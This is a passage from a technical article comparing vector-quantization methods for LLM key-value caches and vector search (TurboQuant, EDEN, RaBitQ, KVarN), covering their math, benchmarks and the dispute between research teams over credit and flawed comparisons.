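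$$\lVert k-\tilde k\rVert^2 = \big(\lVert k\rVert-\lVert\tilde k\rVert\big)^2 + 2\,\lVert k\rVert\,\lVert\tilde k\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first part is the error in length and the second is the error in direction, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The largest errors were mostly in length. A key that is too long or too short multiplies all of its attention scores by the wrong factor.

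KVarN applies a Hadamard transform to each token. Once it has a block of 128 tokens, it rescales the block's rows and columns in turn until all tokens and all channels have about the same variance. It then rounds the numbers to evenly spaced levels and stores both sets of scales. The method uses 2.3 bits per number and needs no calibration. On Qwen3-4B, rescaling a block takes 1.9 milliseconds, while generating its 128 tokens takes more than a second.

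Huawei compared KVarN with vLLM's TurboQuant format with 3-bit keys and values. These are the percentages of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Bits per number | AIME24, Qwen3-4B | AIME24, Phi-4 | MATH500, Qwen3-4B | MATH500, Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 82.6 | 84.9 |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| TurboQuant in vLLM | 4.5 to 4.6 | 48.9 | 52.2 | 77.0 | 74.2 |
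| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 79.2 | 84.8 |

TurboQuant's bit count includes the four layers that vLLM leaves uncompressed. With those layers included, TurboQuant used twice as much memory as KVarN and solved fewer problems. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the 11-point difference on Qwen3-4B amounts to about three problems.

The result agrees with the vLLM study, which also found large losses on competition mathematics with 3-bit keys. Huawei did not test TurboQuant with 4-bit keys or with extra bits for outlier channels, so the result is weaker evidence about those settings. When the models had to retrieve single lines from a long list, TurboQuant did nearly as well as KVarN on Qwen3-4B but scored only about 55% on Phi-4, where most other methods scored above 80%. The drop on Phi-4 looks suspicious, and a software fault could explain it.

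Errors in key length probably don't explain TurboQuant's losses, because TurboQuant stores each key's length separately and vLLM's norm correction restores it almost exactly. KVarN's advantage may come more from its per-channel scales. KVarN builds on KIVI, so its constants should also absorb the shared offset.

### Calibrating or waiting

Calibration can fail on text unlike the calibration samples, a weakness Son and colleagues found in earlier methods with calibrated vector codebooks. *RateQuant* reports that the best bit allocation shifted by up to half a bit between code and ordinary language.

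FlagRot's calibration was more reliable. Its choices, based on English Wikipedia, lowered KIVI's divergence by 24% to 44% on books, code, mathematics, and Chinese and German text. But on Gemma-3-27B, one of the twelve models, selection increased the error. In the layers that attend only to nearby tokens, selection was expected to lower the error in attention scores by 29%, based on the calibration queries, but it raised the error by 29% with the actual queries. Shao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a check that turns selection off in layers where it looks harmful. TurboQuant can't fail this way because it assumes nothing about the queries or the text.

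Methods that compress only complete blocks don't need the samples, but they keep the newest tokens in a larger format. With blocks of 128 tokens, up to 127 tokens are uncompressed at any time, which takes almost 16 MiB in BF16 for Llama-3.1-8B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 1.8 GiB at 2.3 bits per number, so the uncompressed tokens add little. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes only 18 MiB, and the uncompressed tokens can nearly double it. TurboQuant's immediate compression is therefore most valuable on a server with many short conversations, although the cache is least likely to be the main problem there.

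Caches that are not in use can be compressed more slowly and thoroughly. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* describes a method for storing them between turns of a conversation. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which sample vectors vary most, followed by adaptive quantization and entropy coding. After a short calibration, it compresses caches by up to 20 times. Principal component analysis also rotates the vectors, but its aim is the opposite of TurboQuant's. It gathers as much of their variation as possible into a few coordinates, so that the rest need very few bits.

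## Earlier work on the same idea and the dispute over credit

Two groups of researchers say that TurboQuant repeats work they had already published. One group developed DRIVE (2021) and EDEN (2022), which combined a random rotation with the same codebooks as TurboQuant to send vectors between machines. The other developed RaBitQ (2024), a method for compressing search databases, and also objects to how Zandieh and colleagues describe and test RaBitQ. The dispute is partly practical, because EDEN removes the bias in inner products without using a bit for QJL.

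### DRIVE and EDEN

In federated learning, many machines train one model together. Each machine computes a vector of proposed changes to the model, and a server averages the vectors. These vectors can have as many coordinates as the model has parameters, so the machines compress them before sending. The server needs only the average, so unbiased compression is useful. If 1,000 machines send vectors with independent, unbiased errors, the squared error of the average is a thousandth of a single vector's. But if compression shortens every vector by 12%, the average is also 12% too short.

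DRIVE stores 1 bit per coordinate, and EDEN extends it to any bit-width. Both rotate the vector at random. EDEN then rescales the coordinates to a standard deviation of 1 and rounds each to the nearest entry of a Lloyd-Max codebook for the normal distribution. The receiver looks up the centroids, reverses the rotation and multiplies the result by a scale factor $S$ that the sender computed for that vector. EDEN's 2-bit centroids are ±0.45278 and ±1.51042, and TurboQuant uses the same values divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The DRIVE paper also derives the Beta distribution of a rotated coordinate.

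The same six researchers posted *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* in April 2026. They show that the MSE version of TurboQuant is EDEN with $S$ fixed at 1.

### Choosing the scale factor

Let $y$ be the rotated vector and $q$ the list of centroids chosen for it. EDEN has two formulas for $S$. One minimizes the squared error and the other removes the bias:

$$S_{\text{biased}} = \frac{\langle y, q\rangle}{\lVert q\rVert^2}, \qquad S_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{\langle y, q\rangle}.$$

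For example, suppose $y$ is (0.7, 0.5, −0.1, −0.5), which has length 1, and a 1-bit codebook contains −0.4 and 0.4. Then $q$ is (0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4), with $\langle y, q\rangle = 0.72$ and $\lVert q\rVert^2 = 0.64$. The table also includes vLLM's norm correction, which amounts to a third choice of $S$.

| Choice | $S$ | Reconstructed values | Inner product with the original | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
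| TurboQuant | 1 | ±0.40 | 0.72 | 0.200 |
| EDEN, smallest error | 1.125 | ±0.45 | 0.81 | 0.190 |
| Norm correction | 1.25 | ±0.50 | 0.90 | 0.200 |
| EDEN, unbiased | 1.389 | ±0.556 | 1.00 | 0.235 |

The correct inner product is 1, and the unbiased choice always gives this value because $\langle y, S q\rangle = \lVert y\rVert^2$ for any codebook. The reconstruction therefore has exactly the right component along the original vector. The remaining error is perpendicular to the original and, as in the MSE version, averages to zero over uniformly random rotations, so the average reconstruction equals the original.

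The sender can multiply the length it has to store anyway by $S$, so the correction takes no extra space. TurboQuant's inner-product version needs one bit per coordinate and a second stored length.

Removing the bias this way raises the squared error slightly, from $D_{\text{mse}}$ to about $D_{\text{mse}}/(1-D_{\text{mse}})$ in high dimensions, and all of this error is perpendicular to the original vector. For a query of length 1 that is nearly perpendicular to the stored vector, the variance of the estimated inner product is this squared error divided by $d$.

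| Bits | Unbiased EDEN | TurboQuant, inner-product version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57/d | 1.57/d |
| 2 | 0.133/d | 0.57/d |
| 3 | 0.036/d | 0.184/d |
| 4 | 0.010/d | 0.054/d |

EDEN is therefore more accurate at 2 bits than the inner-product version is at 3, and more accurate at 3 bits than that version is at 4. At 1 bit, EDEN is as accurate as the inner-product version at 2. The EDEN developers found the same ordering in their experiments, in dimensions up to 4,096.

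They give three reasons for the difference. First, the first stage of the inner-product version uses $S = 1$ instead of the best scale. Second, QJL is a less accurate 1-bit quantizer than DRIVE. Third, even with a better 1-bit quantizer for the residual, splitting the bits between two stages is less accurate than using them all in a single unbiased quantizer.

The fixed scale does much less harm to the MSE version. At 128 dimensions, the best choice of $S$ lowered its mean-squared error by 0.13%, 0.68%, 1.48% and 2.25% at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. Even the largest gain is worth less than a fiftieth of a bit per coordinate, and the gains shrink as the dimension grows. The EDEN developers accurately call the fixed scale "suboptimal", but the two methods have almost the same squared error.

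### How RaBitQ works

Jianyang Gao and Cheng Long of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published the original 1-bit RaBitQ in May 2024. They extended it to more bits with four colleagues that September. RaBitQ stores a vector in these steps:

1. Rotate the vector at random, with the same rotation for all vectors.
2. Multiply it by a stretch factor $t$.
3. Round each coordinate to an evenly spaced grid. At 2 bits the grid is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.
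4. Store the grid positions as integers, together with one scale factor for the vector.

The most accurate version of RaBitQ tries every stretch that leads to a different set of integers and keeps the one whose result is closest in direction to the original. For the vector (0.7, 0.5, −0.1, −0.5) at 2 bits, only three directions are possible. With a stretch of $t = 1$, every coordinate rounds to ±0.5, and the cosine between the result and the original is 0.900. With $t = 1.5$, the result is (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.924. With $t = 2.5$, it is (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5), with a cosine of 0.983, so RaBitQ keeps this one. A faster version uses one precomputed stretch for all vectors.

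The stored scale factor, as Gao and colleagues write it, is

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert \hat x\rVert\,\cos(x,\hat x)},$$

where $\hat x$ is the rounded grid vector. Writing out the cosine turns this into $\lVert x\rVert^2/\langle x,\hat x\rangle$, which is EDEN's unbiased scale. RaBitQ and EDEN therefore remove the bias in the same way and differ in how they space the levels.

Evenly spaced levels lose little accuracy if the stretch is well chosen. For normally distributed numbers, the best such levels have a mean-squared error of 0.119 at 2 bits, compared with 0.117 for the Lloyd-Max codebook. At 4 bits the figures are 0.0115 and 0.0095. Even spacing lets a processor multiply the query directly by the stored integers, without looking up centroids. The processor can also compute a rough score from the first bit of each integer and read the other bits only for vectors whose score is promising.

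### Who introduced the rotation

Gao's main complaint is about how Zandieh and colleagues describe RaBitQ in the April 2025 paper. They call it a "grid-based PQ method" (PQ is product quantization) that projects a uniform grid onto the sphere and searches for the nearest point, but they do not mention that it rotates the vectors first. In *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, a public statement from March 2026, Gao says they had the information, because Majid Daliri, the TurboQuant paper's second author, had written to the RaBitQ team in January 2025 for help debugging a Python translation of their code. Gao adds that a reviewer at ICLR pointed out the similarity and asked for a fuller comparison, and that Zandieh and colleagues then moved the description of RaBitQ to an appendix in the final version.

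The TurboQuant team replied by email that random rotation had become "a standard technique in the field" and that they could not cite every method that used it. Daliri later posted a longer reply on OpenReview. According to Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, Daliri denied that TurboQuant builds on RaBitQ and named three earlier papers that rotate vectors, including QuIP and QuaRot. Daliri said the novelty lies in the exact Beta distribution of the rotated coordinates and the optimal quantizer for each coordinate that follows from it.

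The reply is right that the rotation is older than RaBitQ. By 2017, researchers were already rotating vectors before quantizing them, and DRIVE appeared in 2021 and QuIP in 2023. The search company Elastic therefore seems too generous in crediting RaBitQ with first proposing this general idea. Gao makes the narrower claim that RaBitQ was the first to combine the rotation with optimal guarantees for this problem.

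However, even a standard technique can deserve a mention when a paper describes its closest competitor. Readers of the April 2025 text would not learn that RaBitQ and TurboQuant start with the same step, so they would probably think the two methods differ more than they do.

Daliri's account of the novelty also conflicts with the earlier papers from the other group. DRIVE contains the Beta distribution, and EDEN contains the Lloyd-Max codebook for rotated coordinates. The reply is a reasonable answer to Gao on this point, since RaBitQ uses a different codebook, but it credits TurboQuant with what the EDEN developers had published three years earlier.

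### Whether RaBitQ's guarantee is optimal

Zandieh and colleagues wrote that RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees are "suboptimal, likely due to loose analysis", and gave no derivation. The extended RaBitQ paper, by Gao, Gou and colleagues, in *Practical and Asymptotically Optimal Quantization of High-Dimensional Vectors in Euclidean Space*, has "asymptotically optimal" in its title. Its Theorem 3.2 concerns the number of bits needed to keep the error of an inner product below $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For vectors of length 1, this number is

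$$b = \Theta(\log K), \quad \text{where} \quad K = \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d\,\epsilon^2}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Noga Alon and Bo'az Klartag proved in 2017 that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Ann and colleagues, who developed neither RaBitQ nor TurboQuant, list the same guarantee for RaBitQ.

TurboQuant's Theorem 2 limits the variance of the error instead. Gao and colleagues convert this into a probability bound using Chebyshev's inequality, under which the probability of an error larger than $\epsilon$ is at most the variance divided by $\epsilon^2$. Each extra bit divides the variance by about 4, so lowering the permitted failure rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, would take about 6.6 more bits per coordinate. In RaBitQ's formula, the same change only triples the quantity inside the outer logarithm,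 which takes about 0.8 more bits if each bit again reduces the squared error fourfold.

This comparison is about what each team proved, so large errors are not necessarily that much more frequent with TurboQuant. Ann and colleagues have since derived a stronger bound for it.

According to Machine Heart, Daliri explained the original wording by arguing that RaBitQ's main theorem leaves unspecified a constant that could make the error grow exponentially. The concern has some basis, because a theorem with $\Theta$ would still hold if a method needed twice as many bits as the best one. At 4 bits, such a method's error would be proportional to $1/4^2$ instead of $1/4^4$, making it 16 times larger. But Daliri also accepted that the proof in RaBitQ's appendix gives a strict bound and promised to correct the manuscript, so the two sides now agree on this charge.

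### The timing results

TurboQuant's designers also meant it for vector search, which finds, among millions of stored vectors, the one with the largest inner product with a query. Zandieh and colleagues compared it with product quantization and RaBitQ on 100,000 vectors at a time. Two datasets contain DBpedia vectors, with 1,536 coordinates in one and 3,072 in the other. The third, GloVe, contains word vectors with 200 coordinates. They reported these times, in seconds, for compressing each dataset to 4 bits per coordinate.

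| Method | 200 coordinates | 1,536 coordinates | 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quantization | 37.04 | 239.75 | 494.42 |
| RaBitQ | 597.25 | 2,267.59 | 3,957.19 |
| TurboQuant | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 0.0021 |

The speed comparison between TurboQuant and RaBitQ ran the two methods on very different hardware. TurboQuant ran on an A100 GPU, while RaBitQ ran on one processor core in the TurboQuant team's own Python translation. At 1,536 coordinates, this makes RaBitQ appear 1.7 million times slower, taking 38 minutes compared with about a thousandth of a second for TurboQuant. Gao quotes a May 2025 email in which Daliri confirmed that the team had used "a single-core CPU instance" with multiprocessing turned off. RaBitQ's public C++ code uses many cores by default.

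The April 2025 paper does not disclose this. Zandieh and colleagues state that all their experiments used a single A100, and that RaBitQ runs slowly on a CPU because it cannot use a GPU, a problem they describe as inherent in the algorithm. Shi, Gao and colleagues have since built a GPU version with Nvidia engineers as part of Nvidia's cuVS search library, which they describe in *GPU-Native Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with IVF-RaBitQ* (2026).

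The figures for TurboQuant are doubtful as well. Rotating 100,000 vectors of 3,072 coordinates with a full matrix takes about 1.9 trillion multiplications and additions. Nvidia rates the A100 at no more than 312 trillion a second for ordinary 16-bit matrices, so the rotation alone should take at least 0.006 seconds, about three times the total in the table. A Hadamard transform could be fast enough, but the paper describes a full rotation. Alternatively, the timer may have stopped before the GPU finished, an easy mistake because programs send work to a GPU and continue without waiting for it.

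Gao and colleagues repeated the test in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, using the code that the TurboQuant team had posted on OpenReview. On the same type of GPU, TurboQuant took up to about 100 times as long as the TurboQuant paper reports. A GPU version of RaBitQ was 1.2 times as fast as TurboQuant on vectors with 200 coordinates and 1.8 times as fast on those with 1,536 and 3,072. RaBitQ's fastest CPU version, running on a 48-core server, had a speed of the same order of magnitude as TurboQuant's on the GPU.

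These results refute the ratio of 1.7 million, but the factor of 1.8 deserves less weight because it comes from comparing the RaBitQ team's own GPU program with PyTorch research code that nobody had tuned for speed. Both methods spend much of their time on the same rotation, so there is no obvious reason for either to be much faster.

Daliri replied that running time was not central to the paper, whose contribution was the tradeoff between compression and quality. This is true of the theorems and most of the experiments, but it is harder to reconcile with the April 2025 abstract, in which Zandieh and colleagues say that TurboQuant reduces the time for building a search index "to virtually zero". That claim holds in comparison with product quantization, which must first fit its codebooks to the data.

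### The recall results

Zandieh and colleagues measured search accuracy by counting how often the true best match was among the top $k$ results from the compressed vectors. They found that TurboQuant beat both other methods on all three datasets, at 2 and 4 bits.

Gao and colleagues got the opposite ranking from the TurboQuant paper. They ran each setting ten times with different random rotations, and RaBitQ had higher average recall than TurboQuant on every dataset at both bit-widths. The gap was widest at 2 bits and for small $k$. With larger $k$, every method found nearly all the best matches. The TurboQuant paper's recall figure for RaBitQ was more than a standard deviation below the average of these ten runs, so one unlucky rotation is not a very likely explanation.

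Gao and colleagues have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they published their code, and a second group found a similar weakness. When the EDEN developers reran the recall experiments, unbiased EDEN did better than TurboQuant's inner-product version on the GloVe and OpenAI vectors at both bit-widths.

In the replication, the MSE version also had higher recall than the inner-product version in every setting, even though Zandieh and colleagues designed the inner-product version for estimating inner products. The earlier formulas for bias and variance explain this, because the MSE version shrinks all scores uniformly, which leaves their order unchanged, while the correction in the inner-product version makes the random errors larger. The TurboQuant paper does not specify which version produced its own recall figures.

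RaBitQ's evenly spaced levels are slightly less accurate than the MSE version's levels, so its lead at 4 bits probably comes from the scale factor. With $S = 1$, rounding makes some vectors a little too long and others too short along their own direction, whereas the unbiased scale corrects each one exactly. The remaining error is perpendicular to the stored vector and affects a score less when the query points in a similar direction. If the cosine between them is 0.7, the variance is about half as large as for a perpendicular query. The best match to a query usually has a fairly high cosine, so this reduces error in the cases that determine recall.

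Google has nonetheless used TurboQuant for search. *GINGER* (Mirrokni, 2026) describes an open-source search library that Google released in November 2026. The library uses a two-level form of TurboQuant, in which a single code provides rough scores for finding candidates and precise scores for ranking them. At 95% recall, it handled on average 1.8 times as many queries per second as the fastest competitor on each dataset. Much of that gain may come from how the library builds and stores its search graph, so it is weak evidence about TurboQuant's accuracy relative to RaBitQ's. Elastic reports that its own quantizer is 10 to 40 times as fast as TurboQuant on ordinary processors.

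### Corrections and the response from ICLR

The two sides disagree about when the complaints began. According to Machine Heart, Daliri wrote that the critics spoke up only after TurboQuant had become well known. According to Gao, the RaBitQ team explained their theorem to Daliri by email in May 2025, asked for corrections, and wrote to the ICLR program chairs in November 2025, before the paper was accepted. The quoted email about the single core is from the May exchange, which supports Gao's account at least for the timing test.

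In March 2026 the RaBitQ team wrote to all four TurboQuant authors. According to Gao, Amir Zandieh promised to correct the statements about RaBitQ's guarantee and the timing test, but only after the conference, and declined to add a discussion of the similarity between the methods. The conference ended on 27 April, and it is unclear whether the corrections have appeared since.

Gao says the program chairs did not answer the November 2025 message. In March 2026 the RaBitQ team sent a formal complaint to the conference's general, program and ethics chairs. On 20 April, ICLR's website still listed the paper by Zandieh and colleagues as a poster, and the conference does not seem to have announced a decision. According to Machine Heart, one reviewer who had given the paper a high score later complained that the final version still did not discuss how its design differs from RaBitQ's.

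### What the dispute means for the cache

The question of credit is separate from whether the method works. A good result on the cache would not settle who had the idea, and the accuracy that Kurtić and colleagues measured in vLLM would be the same even if every charge were upheld.

The versions of TurboQuant in use have also moved closer to the earlier work. vLLM and AMD leave out QJL, so the keys need only a rotation, a Lloyd-Max codebook and a stored length. vLLM's norm correction adds a scale factor for each vector. The result is very nearly EDEN, so switching to EDEN's formula for the scale would probably not fix the 3-bit keys that did badly in vLLM's tests.

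TurboQuant's own contributions include the lower bound in Theorem 3, which needed a repair, the combination of the codebook with QJL, and the application to the key-value cache. The EDEN developers credit the paper with showing that this kind of compression is useful in various settings.

RaBitQ may work better than TurboQuant in the cache at very low bit-widths. Gao and colleagues tested both methods in the same cache software with a version of Google's needle-in-a-haystack test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the MSE version of TurboQuant and stored values at 2 bits throughout, so the bit-widths in the table apply only to keys.

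| Bits for keys | Uncompressed | RaBitQ | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.709 |
| 3.5 | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.962 |

On LongBench-E, the gap at 2.5 bits was much smaller, with RaBitQ averaging 48.64 and TurboQuant 47.78. Gao and colleagues attribute TurboQuant's poor retrieval score to its choice of centroids. But the two codebooks are about equally accurate at 2 bits, so the scale factor seems a more likely cause. If rounding stretches some keys and shrinks others, the large offset that keys often share no longer cancels in the softmax. A scale factor for each key would prevent most of this without using more storage.

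Their configuration may also explain the paper's puzzling bit counts. They include the two stored lengths in the count, which brings the 2.5-bit setting to its stated size. The same method gives exactly 3.5 bits for 32 channels at 4 bits and 96 at 3. In each head, they choose the 32 channels with the largest overall size as outliers.

The code on OpenReview is not enough to confirm that Google did the same. It includes a script for LongBench, but Gao and colleagues could not run it as posted because it depends on an unpublished GPU program. It also contained several bugs, including one that prevented the software from ever quantizing newly generated tokens. Zandieh and colleagues say that quantizing these tokens sets TurboQuant apart from KIVI and PolarQuant. The published scores may have come from different code.
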